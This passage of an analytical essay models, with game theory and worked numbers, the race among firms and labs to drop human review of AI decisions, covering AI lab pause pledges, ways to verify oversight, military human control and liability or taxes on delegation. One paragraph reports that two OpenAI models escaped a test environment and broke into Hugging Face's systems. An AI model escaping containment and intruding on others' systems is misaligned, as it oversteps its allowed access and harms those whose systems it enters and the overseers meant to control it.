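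In one version of the model, the betrayed partner imposes the sanction and loses some speed by doing so. In the other, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes it, so there are no enforcing pledgers and only four strategies remain.

If the chance of disaster is 10%, two unsafe teams earn 67.5 each per round, while two teams that honour a pledge earn only 50 each. A team that openly takes risks earns 67.5 even against a pledger, because the pledger is also unsafe when no pledge is in force, and nobody punishes either of them. Open risk-taking therefore spreads. If the chance of disaster is 60%, an open risk-taker earns only 30 against a pledger, while two pledgers earn 50 each, so pledging spreads. Ignoring the small costs, the switch happens at 33%, exactly where safety becomes better for both teams, and a regulator can get this result without knowing the risk.

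Simulations mostly confirm this. Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, enforcing pledgers in the lower part of the middle range, and independent safe teams when the risk is higher. Some false pledgers survive when punishers lose a lot relative to the effect of the punishment. Sanctions by an institution have similar results, though weaker sanctions leave more unsafe behaviour in the middle range.

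Applying this to human review raises a serious problem, because in the model a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Risk-taking is judged by its benefits to the racers, and even a 30% chance of disaster counts as worth taking. If an insurer's errors harm patients, or a laboratory's errors harm the whole world, a right to opt out could protect behaviour that everyone else would want to stop. The teams also learn by copying success, which is a dangerous way to find out about rare disasters. Han and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn how risky a technology is only after it is widely used.

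### Promises triggered by capability

A company can make its restraint depend on what its own AI can do instead of on what its rivals do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

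A capability trigger is useful for deciding when caution matters. But once a model crosses the threshold, the company must hold back even if its rivals do not, just as insurer A must under its unconditional contract. The old policy did have an escape clause, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

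In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor, one executive said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) combines the two kinds of trigger. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it can. This is close to the insurers' conditional promise. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but only while the lead lasts. Delaying then should put it at less of a disadvantage, because no rival is near enough to exploit the delay.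 If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic makes neither promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway.

The change angered people who had believed the earlier policy. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, which makes future coordination harder, and that a company whose commitment depends on its rivals should say so from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. That seems right, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason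 to withdraw an unconditional promise, but its rivals will remember the withdrawal when it offers a conditional one.

### The statements of June and July 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that human review of code had become a bottleneck. A laboratory in that position could move faster by letting AI do more of the checking, so the race to develop AI starts to resemble a delegation race.

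The institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had systems to verify one another's restraint and others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company led.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

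Very little binds the companies so far. Anthropic said only what it expected to do, and it would face no set penalty for doing otherwise. Its scaling policy has slightly more force, because an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed the main procedures. But that check does not cover results, and Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The employees who signed the letter cannot bind their employers either. They were asking for the means to make a later promise binding, which the insurers already have in their contract.

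Critics have questioned how much the statements mean. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before its June statement. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a company risks little by making a conditional promise if it expects the condition never to hold. Motives matter less if the promise is binding, because the company must then keep it if the condition is met.

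Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thinks the July letter plays down the danger. For example, it says only that society "may need" to buy time. Mowshowitz would have liked stronger language too, but thinks the cautious wording let more people, and more important ones, sign.

Under its scaling policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough to meet the condition. A company that would profit from going ahead has a reason to find the evidence weak.

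Capability triggers have the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the risk level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, but OpenAI had not confirmed this either way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It is hard to tell whether the pledge played any part in the pause.

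Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. In September, five state lawmakers asked the laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). An outside adjudicator would have less to gain than the laboratories from a decision that favoured them.

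Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant ones are careful. If there were nine, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful, all nine would be careful only 39% of the time.

A strict condition does prevent free-riding. Suppose ten insurers agree to a contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed. An insurer that refuses gets 2 instead of 4, so it cannot profit from the others' restraint. Now suppose that nine signatures are enough, so the contract can take effect even if one insurer refuses. The nine then get 3.5 each, while the outsider gets 5. None of the nine would leave, since that would cancel the contract and reduce its own payoff to 2. But every insurer would prefer to be the outsider, so they might all delay signing.

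The strict contract fails if even one rival prefers the race, perhaps because it expects to win or does not believe in the danger. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was missing from the July letter. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone.

One response is to require fewer parties. Anthropic's June statement concerns only developers at or near the frontier, and Mowshowitz's post on the letter includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to start. But if the leaders slow down, other developers will catch up, and the agreement will eventually have to include them too. The lawmakers who proposed a joint framework did not see it as a replacement for government action, and a law can apply to a company that would never sign.

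## Making human oversight visible and checkable

If insurer A cuts human review, insurer B cannot retaliate or claim a deposit for breach of contract unless it finds out. B can look up A's premiums, but A's reviewers work inside A's offices, so B has to rely on indirect evidence of a cut.

### What outsiders can observe

| Evidence | How an insurer could fake it | What it would prove if genuine |
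|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Publish it and ignore it | What the insurer promised, which makes a later breach easier to establish |
| Number of reviewers | Count staff who have other duties or cannot change a decision | The most time that reviewers could have spent on each case |
| Time per case | Leave files open on the screen | That a very fast reviewer did not read the file, but not that a slow one did |
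| Override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change | Have reviewers change trivial details | That reviewers have some authority to change decisions |
| Signed logs | Let software sign, or enter false information from the start | Which account approved each decision, and that nobody has altered the record since |
| Results on planted errors | Warn the reviewers, or send the test files to the best of them | How often reviewers catch errors of the kind planted |

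Staff numbers are a crude measure, but payroll and tax records make them fairly hard to fake. In the Cigna case, 300,000 refusals at the alleged 1.2 seconds each come to 100 hours of work. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for about 125 people. If an insurer made that many refusals in ten weeks with only 20 reviewers, a competitor could calculate that each refusal got at most 1.6 minutes on average, regardless of the insurer's written policy.

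Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If reviewers change 1% of the AI's decisions, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how often the AI is wrong. For example, if independent doctors re-examine a random sample of a medical AI's decisions and find errors in 5% of them, reviewers who change 1% are catching at most a fifth of the errors.

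Planting errors is the most direct way to test review. An auditor slips invented files containing wrongful refusals into the queue, counts how many the reviewers correct, and makes sure no refusal letters go out for these files. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The method also exposes reviewers who are at their desks but have stopped paying attention, which a signed log cannot do. However, an insurer could use AI to spot files that look artificial and warn its reviewers, so the auditor would do better to adapt real cases. Reviewers who catch a wrong diagnosis code may also still miss a subtle medical mistake.

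A company's own statistics may reveal little, as a figure from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, illustrates. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI wrote 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, but that only 11.9% of merge requests were "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88.1% is the share that needed a human.

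This is the company's own count, and it is based on how many rounds of instructions engineers give the AI, not on whether they review its work. A change merged unread after ten rounds would count towards the 88%, but a change made from a single instruction would not, even if the engineer then studied every line. The figure also depends heavily on how DeepMind defines an autonomous change. If DeepMind called a change autonomous only when it took fewer than two rounds, the human share would probably rise without any engineer working differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that "humans remain involved" in AI research, but as part of an assessment of how far AI is automating that research, not of whether people check its work well.

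Google also says that human developers review its AI-generated code, which makes up 75% of its new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. That is closer to what a rival would want to know, but the percentage describes who wrote the code. A rival would still need to learn how long the developers spend on review and how many planted bugs they find.

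### How likely discovery has to be

The basic repeated game assumes that each insurer immediately sees what the other has done. Suppose A secretly drops review for a year while B keeps it. At the end of the year, B discovers the breach with probability d, the detection probability. If it does, both insurers drop review for good. Otherwise, A can resume review without B ever knowing. A's choice can be worked out in four steps.

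1. By cheating, A gains 5 − 4 = 1 this year.

2. If B finds out, A gets 2 instead of 4 in every later year. Discounted to the present, these losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ).

3. B finds out with probability d, so A's expected loss is d × 2δ/(1 − δ).

4. Restraint holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, which means

d ≥ (1 − δ)(5 − 4)/(δ(4 − 2)) = (1 − δ)/(2δ).

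An insurer that planned to cheat for many years would face the same comparison each year, so the same condition deters it.

With a discount factor of 0.9, B needs only about a 6% chance per year of discovering a breach. The required chance rises to 50% at a discount factor of 0.5 and to 100% at 1/3, which is the threshold for the grim trigger when every breach is visible.

A 6% chance of discovery each year is surprisingly low, since a breach would then last 18 years on average. It is enough only if B would never stop retaliating. If B would return to review after three years of retaliation, the chance would have to be 21% a year.

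A company's own staff may supply much of the evidence about whether its human oversight is real. If an insurer has 200 reviewers, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of telling outsiders that the reviews are a sham, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one will. Dismissing the reviewers doesn't remove this risk, because they still know what happened.

Random checks can deter small breaches as well as large ones. Suppose A skips review in a tenth of its cases and gains 0.1 a year by doing so. An auditor who examines one randomly chosen case a year has a one in ten chance of picking an unreviewed one. Because the gain and the chance of being caught shrink together, one check a year deters breaches of any size if δ is at least 1/3 and the auditor can always tell real review from sham review. If the auditor recognises only half of the shams, δ must be at least 1/2.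 More checks help if the auditor misses shams by chance, but not if A has learned to fake review perfectly.

### When honest rivals look guilty

Ending cooperation for good over one unreviewed file would be reckless, because reviewers at even a careful insurer sometimes skip one, and inspectors make mistakes too. B might also use its own results to judge whether A is cheating. In the example, B's payoff falls from 4 to 0 as soon as A cheats, but a real insurer that had a terrible year would have to guess whether a cheating competitor, a recession or its own mistakes had caused it.

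Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that if the price drops below a set level, they will all compete for a fixed period and then cooperate again.

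This threat deters cheating, so in equilibrium nobody cheats and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, but they have to fight the price war anyway. If they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone was honest, a firm could cheat without being punished.

Honest insurers would face the same periodic breakdowns. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each year there is a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which one of the two insurers appears to have cut review although neither has. The table compares the results with those of a system without false alarms. The average payoff uses the discount factor to give later years less weight.

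| How long both go without review after an alarm | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm needed in a year when an insurer cheats | Average yearly payoff to each honest insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently | None | 6% | 4 |
| Permanently | 5% | 13% | 3.38 |
| Three years | None | 21% | 4 |
| Three years | 5% | 28% | 3.78 |

False alarms make cheating harder to deter for two reasons. First, cooperation is worth less to an insurer if it may soon collapse anyway. Second, an insurer that might be punished even if it is honest will consider only how much cheating adds to that risk. If the chance of an alarm is 5% for an honest insurer and 13% for one that cheats, only the extra 8 percentage points deter cheating.

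Shorter retaliation makes false alarms less harmful but requires better detection. With three-year breakdowns, the insurers would still spend about one year in eight without review, although neither had ever cheated.

A second, independent check after each alarm would help. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of accusing an honest insurer and a 50% chance of catching a cheat. If the insurers retaliate only when both checks point to a breach, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25%, while the chance of catching a cheat is still 25%. These rates are enough to support permanent retaliation, and honest insurers average 3.96 a year. But the checks must be independent, because two auditors who read the same faulty log will probably make the same mistake.

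### When inspection reveals too much

More intrusive inspection would reduce both missed breaches and false alarms, but it could also reveal secrets to a rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without endangering its security. Coe and Vaynman find evidence that this trade-off undermined arms control in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

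The insurers' game can include this cost. Suppose that inspections expose business secrets worth s a year to each insurer, and that inspections stop if cooperation breaks down. Joint restraint is then worth 4 − s a year. A cheat that is caught loses only 2 − s a year, so the threat of a breakdown is weaker and detection has to be better:

d ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ(2 − s)).

With a δ of 0.9, a light inspection that catches 5% of breaches and loses each insurer 0.2 a year in secrets narrowly fails to deter cheating, because it would need to catch 6.2%. An intrusive inspection that catches 60% but loses each insurer 1.9 also fails, because restraint is then worth so little more than the race that even certain discovery would not deter cheating. An intermediate inspection that catches 30% and loses each insurer 1 works comfortably, since it needs to catch only 11%. Some rivals may have no such intermediate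 option.

The formula treats the loss of secrets as a steady harm that ends when inspections do. States often fear a sudden and permanent loss, because an enemy that learned where a weapon is or how to defeat it would still know after inspections ended. That fear may make them refuse even a single visit.

AI companies already face a version of this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

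METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. This is a reasonable compromise, but a rival sees METR's conclusions and very little of the evidence behind them. The rival has to trust METR's judgement, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

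### Inspectors, secure logs and limited disclosure

An inspector who sees everything and publishes little can reduce leaks of secrets if both sides trust the inspector. However, the inspector may depend on the inspected company for future work. Inspectors are most useful when they have something physical to examine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. The treaty's inspectors would concentrate on the specialised chips used to train advanced AI, which are expensive, come from few suppliers, and have to be used by the thousand.

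Under the proposal, states would locate existing chips through purchase records, intelligence work, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 leading chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could replace some visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could still leak sensitive information.

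This proposal concerns AI development, and only part of it applies to delegation. An inspector might be able to tell whether a chip is training a new AI or running an existing one, but not whether a doctor reads the answers of an AI that assesses insurance claims, because the AI uses the chips the same way in either case. Monitoring could perhaps show roughly how many decisions the AI makes. An inspector could then compare that number with the reviewers' working hours and calculate, as in the Cigna case, the most time they could have spent per decision.

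Secure logging protects the record of who reviewed what. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry also changes every later fingerprint. If the insurer deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party every evening, an auditor can detect any later change to earlier reviews. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the patients or the insurer's methods. But secure logging doesn't prevent the insurer from recording false entries in the first place.

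The fingerprints let the insurer disclose a small part of the log and keep the rest secret. After the insurer deposits the fingerprint, the auditor picks cases at random, and the insurer opens only those files. The insurer cannot tidy them up in advance because it does not know which ones the auditor will choose. If a tenth of the cases have no record of review, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

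Zero-knowledge proofs could disclose even less. These are mathematical procedures that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. An insurer might prove, for instance, that every refusal in its log has a licensed doctor's signature, without showing any files. The proof would cover only the contents of the log, so the insurer would still have to show by other means that a doctor had examined each case.

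In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) apply the idea to a physical object. They describe how an inspector could confirm that a warhead matches a reference warhead without learning its design. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. The owner has secretly preloaded each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. A genuine warhead therefore produces a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design, while a fake produces a visible pattern. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on each warhead, so the owner cannot load one set to hide a fake without risking detection.

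Planted errors are probably the closest thing human review has to the reference warhead, because an inspector can learn how many the reviewers caught without learning how the insurer's AI works. Combining them with a secure log would make it harder for the insurer to give the test files special treatment and hide it afterwards.

### Military systems

Human control is hardest to verify in armed forces because it often depends on procedure, which can't be counted the way satellites count missile silos and inspectors count warheads. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. A software update could also turn one into the other within minutes, so a clean inspection would be weak evidence about the following day. Soldiers face severe penalties for revealing secrets, so an insurer has less reason to fear detection by whistleblowers.

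The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is especially severe here. To show that a person approves each strike, a state might have to reveal how its weapons choose targets, how they communicate and how long approval takes. An enemy could use that information to jam the weapons or attack faster than the officers who approve strikes can respond.

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define human control or provide for inspections. Neither may be necessary as long as each government has its own reasons to keep people in charge. A machine that treated a sensor fault as an attack could destroy the country that relied on it, so keeping human control may be each side's best choice whatever the other does, in which case the two governments do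 not face a prisoner's dilemma.

But fear of a surprise attack can change this calculation. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system to launch missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. The system they eventually built, Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. A rival that suspected the bunker was empty would have had no safe way to find out, and the Soviet Union would have had no easy way to reassure it.

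Armies face stronger pressure to delegate with conventional weapons, because one that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules legally binding.

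The drafters could make the rules easier to check by regulating what a weapon can do as well as how soldiers use it. If a drone keeps choosing new targets after its radio link is jammed, no person is approving each strike, and an enemy can see this on the battlefield without inspecting any code. A ban on such weapons would therefore be partly verifiable, though compliance would not prove that an officer with a working link had time to think before approving a strike.

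States could keep sealed logs of who approved each strike and what information they had, and deposit only cryptographic fingerprints of the logs with a neutral party. After a disputed attack, investigators could open the relevant entries and leave the rest closed. A state could refuse to open them, but it could not alter them undetected, and its rivals would learn something from the refusal.

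## Liability and taxes on delegation

Unlike contracts and inspections, liability and taxes can restrain rivals that haven't agreed to them. If dropping human review harms patients and an insurer has to pay for that harm, dropping review becomes less attractive to the insurer whatever its competitor does.

### How large the charge must be

The delegation charge, L, is the expected cost that liability or a tax adds to dropping review. It is in addition to the cost of the appeals and lawsuits that the original payoffs already include.

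| | Insurer B keeps review | Insurer B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A keeps review** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 − L |
| **Insurer A drops review** | A gets 5 − L, B gets 0 | A gets 2 − L, B gets 2 − L |

The thresholds are again 1 and 2, the two gains from dropping review in the original game. A charge below 1 changes nobody's choice. A charge between 1 and 2 produces a stag hunt, in which the insurers still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium. A charge above 2 makes keeping review the dominant strategy.

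If the charge is too small, such as 0.9, both insurers still drop review and each ends up with 1.1 instead of 2. Patients may get some compensation, but the insurers check no more refusals than before.

Lawsuits produce such a charge only indirectly. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) models a firm that decides how well to maintain its staff's ability to step in when AI fails. Staff sometimes correct the failure, and the firm pays only for failures that somebody can verify.

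Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's AI wrongly refuses 5% of requests and that reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Patients prove 10% of the errors that get through, and each proven error costs the insurer $10,000. The insurer expects to pay 5% × 40% × 10% × $10,000 = $20 per request with review and $50 without it, so the charge for dropping review is $30 per request. That is more than the $25 a review costs, but it doesn't make up for the customers the insurer could win with lower premiums. If patients could prove only 5% of the errors, the charge would be $15, less than the cost of the review.

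The charge also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they caught only 6% of the errors, dropping them would add just $3 per request. Liability for harm thus rewards effective review and gives almost no reason to keep ineffective review. It also has an advantage over the logs and staff counts that rivals would otherwise rely on, because nobody has to inspect the reviewers.

### Strict liability and negligence

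Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take due care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create.

Strict liability and negligence can both induce the right amount of care, but negligence leaves too much of the risky activity. Shavell's example is a taxi driver who drives carefully and so owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Fares don't reflect those accidents, so passengers take too many rides and pedestrians suffer more injuries than they would if fares were higher. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, so fares rise and people take fewer rides.

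A health insurer decides how many treatments need its approval in advance. AI makes each assessment cheap, so the insurer may require approval for far more treatments, while its reviewers still miss 40% of wrongful refusals. If keeping reviewers counts as due care, the insurer owes nothing for the errors they miss and has no reason to consider those errors when it requires approval for more treatments. Under strict liability, it has a reason to consider them because it must pay for them.

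Negligence may nevertheless give insurers a stronger reason to keep review. In the example above, an insurer that kept review would pay nothing under negligence instead of $20, while one that dropped it could still pay $50. Dropping review would then add $50 to the insurer's liability, not $30. The $50 figure assumes that courts make a careless insurer pay for all its errors. If they count only the errors that reviewers would have caught, dropping review adds $30 under both rules.

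The greater difficulty with negligence is that a court must decide what counts as due care. Shavell assumes for simplicity that courts can determine this, but a judge who accepts a doctor's signature as due care would let an insurer escape liability with reviews lasting 1.2 seconds. Courts might also judge an insurer partly by what its competitors do, and the charge would then shrink as more insurers dropped review. If the charge were 2.5 for an insurer that dropped review alone but only 1.5 when both insurers did, both dropping review would still be an equilibrium.

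Shavell's comparison leaves out legal costs. It also assumes competitive markets, as Tsuneki (2009) points out in *Socially Optimal Liability Rules for Firms with Natural Monopoly*, so it may not apply well to a health insurer with little local competition.

### Why the charge is usually too low

Suppose dropping review harms patients by 5 a year, in the same units as the insurers' payoffs. If an insurer paid for all of the harm, the charge L would be 5 and insurers would keep review. L reaches 1 if the insurer pays for 20% of the harm, and 2 if it pays for 40%.

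Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons why those who cause harm may pay too little: they may be unable to pay in full, and their victims may not sue. The second matters most for everyday decisions. A patient may never learn that the refusal came from software. A patient who does must show that the refusal caused the later illness, which is hard if they were already sick. If half the victims realise what happened and half of those can prove it, the insurer pays for 25% of the harm and L is 1.25.

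Insolvency matters most for disasters. An average harm of 5 a year could come from many small errors, or from a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing 500. A company worth 50 can pay for the small errors. After the disaster it can pay only 50, so its expected payment is 0.5 a year and the charge has no effect. A company could deliberately put itself in this position by handing its decisions to a subsidiary with few assets.

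Courts could multiply damages to make up for lawsuits that are never brought. If only a quarter of the harm leads to payment, quadrupling the damages brings L back to 5. But this does not help when the company cannot pay even the original damages.

Companies could also raise the charge themselves by promising clients a payment if human oversight fails. English courts limit such promises by refusing to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) examines how high the penalty can be when that interest is in keeping humans as a fallback for an AI's work. A similar limit could apply to deposits rivals might forfeit for breaking a pact.

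Some harm is spread across so many people that lawsuits rarely address it. If two million customers each lose $20, few will bother to sue alone, though a class action might combine their claims. If careless automation makes the public distrust a whole industry, or reduces what people can afford to buy, no particular person has a claim. A tax can still apply in these cases because it does not require anyone to sue.

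### A tax on automation

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, works out such a tax for firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm chooses the share of its tasks to automate, a. The average share across all N firms is ā. Profit per task is

profit = π₀ + sa − ℓā − (k/2)a².

Here π₀ is profit when nobody automates, and s is the wage saved on an automated task minus the cost of the AI. The term ℓ is the spending the firms' market loses for each automated task, because displaced workers have less to spend. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises faster the more a firm automates.

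Each firm's choice makes up only 1/N of the average, so the firm counts only ℓ/N of the lost spending and automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would automate (s − ℓ)/k. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms.

Using one of the paper's sets of parameters, with the wage set at 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, so s is 0.70. Workers spend half their wages in this market and recover 30% of any income they lose, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k equal to 1 and seven firms:

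- each firm automates 0.70 − 0.35/7 = 65% of its tasks;
- the joint optimum is 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%;
- a tax of 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per automated task closes the gap.

The race hurts the firms as well as the workers. Compared with no automation, each firm gains about 0.061 per task at the joint optimum but only 0.016 at 65% automation.

Whether firms gain from the tax depends on what happens to the revenue. If the government returns it in equal lump sums, each firm gets the full 0.061. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up 0.044 worse off than with no automation, and worse off than in the untaxed race. So firms could reasonably oppose a tax that solved their dilemma, unless they expected to get the money back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend it on helping displaced workers recover their income, because this also reduces ℓ and the tax needed later.

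They compare the tax with five other policies. The last column applies their formulas to the same seven firms.

| Policy | Effect on the gap | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Narrows it | If workers recover 65% of lost income instead of 30%, the gap halves to 15 percentage points |
| Universal basic income | None | Firms still automate 65% |
| Tax on profits | None | Firms still automate 65% |
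| Giving workers a share of profits | Narrows it | Even if workers get all the profits, firms automate 61% |
| Bargaining among firms | Narrows it unless every firm joins | Six firms that agree automate 40%, and the seventh still automates 65% |
| Tax per automated task | Closes it | Firms automate 35% |

A profit tax fails because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever a firm decides. In the insurers' game, a 50% tax on all payoffs turns 4, 2, 5 and 0 into 2, 1, 2.5 and 0, and dropping review is still dominant. Basic income fails in the model because it adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate. Scott, a basic-income advocate, disputes that conclusion in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, but calls the paper's core idea "genuinely good". The paper says that its result covers only the form of basic income it models, and that such payments would still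 support people's living standards.

In the model, the market does not correct itself. Falling wages narrow the gap without closing it, and letting new firms enter can widen it. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm then also automates to take customers from the others. These gains cancel out when every firm does the same, and the tax has to be higher than 0.30 to offset the added incentive.

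The harm in this model is lost consumer demand rather than lost oversight, so an insurer that automated its paperwork and kept excellent reviewers would pay the tax, while one that kept all its staff but told them to approve everything would not. Protecting review would require a tax on each unreviewed decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority, unlike rival firms, can demand payroll and purchasing records. Those records would show how many reviewers an insurer employs, but not whether they read the files.

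The paper also concludes, from a game played once, that no voluntary pact among the firms would hold. If the seven firms played the game every year, saw each other's choices and could reverse their own, a firm that broke a pact would gain 0.045 per task in the first year and lose 0.045 per task in every later year. The grim trigger would then sustain the joint optimum at any discount factor of at least 1/2. The paper gives two reasonable grounds for doubting this, which are that rivals cannot easily observe automation and that much of the investment is irreversible, but neither is part of the model. Both are also questions of fact, and the answers may differ for human review, which a company can switch off and on more easily than it can rebuild a workforce.

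### Who should pay

An insurer may buy its AI from a vendor that built it on another company's model, and several AI agents may handle a request before the insurer refuses it. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* studies how much of the harm from such delegation developers should pay for. In its model, a regulator first sets a liability share, γ, between 0 and 1. Developers then decide how many times to split a job between AI agents. Each handoff can lose context, make auditing harder and blur who is responsible.

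Suppose that successive handoffs save a developer 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and that each imposes a loss of 5 on others. Three handoffs are best overall, because the fourth saves only 4. A developer who pays half the loss makes four handoffs, because each of those saves more than 2.5, and one who pays nothing makes all five.

Hoshino proves that whenever the liability share γ is below 1, developers delegate more than is best for society. But enforcing liability costs money, so the best share is the one where the marginal benefit of raising it equals the marginal cost of enforcement. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would remove three-quarters of the loss.

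The model covers handoffs between AI agents and does not include a human reviewer. It does support spending on cheap ways to establish what happened, such as reliable logs. For the insurers, however, a higher charge increases review only when it crosses certain thresholds, so a regulator that spent heavily to raise L from 0.3 to 0.9 would get no more review.

Dividing liability badly can also be costly. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) shows that if each party in a chain pays only for the harm it causes directly, the inefficiency has no upper limit. One party may spend far too much on precautions while the parties after it would prefer that it fail. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. For the decision to drop review, that is usually the company using the AI, because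 a vendor cannot make its customer's doctors read files.

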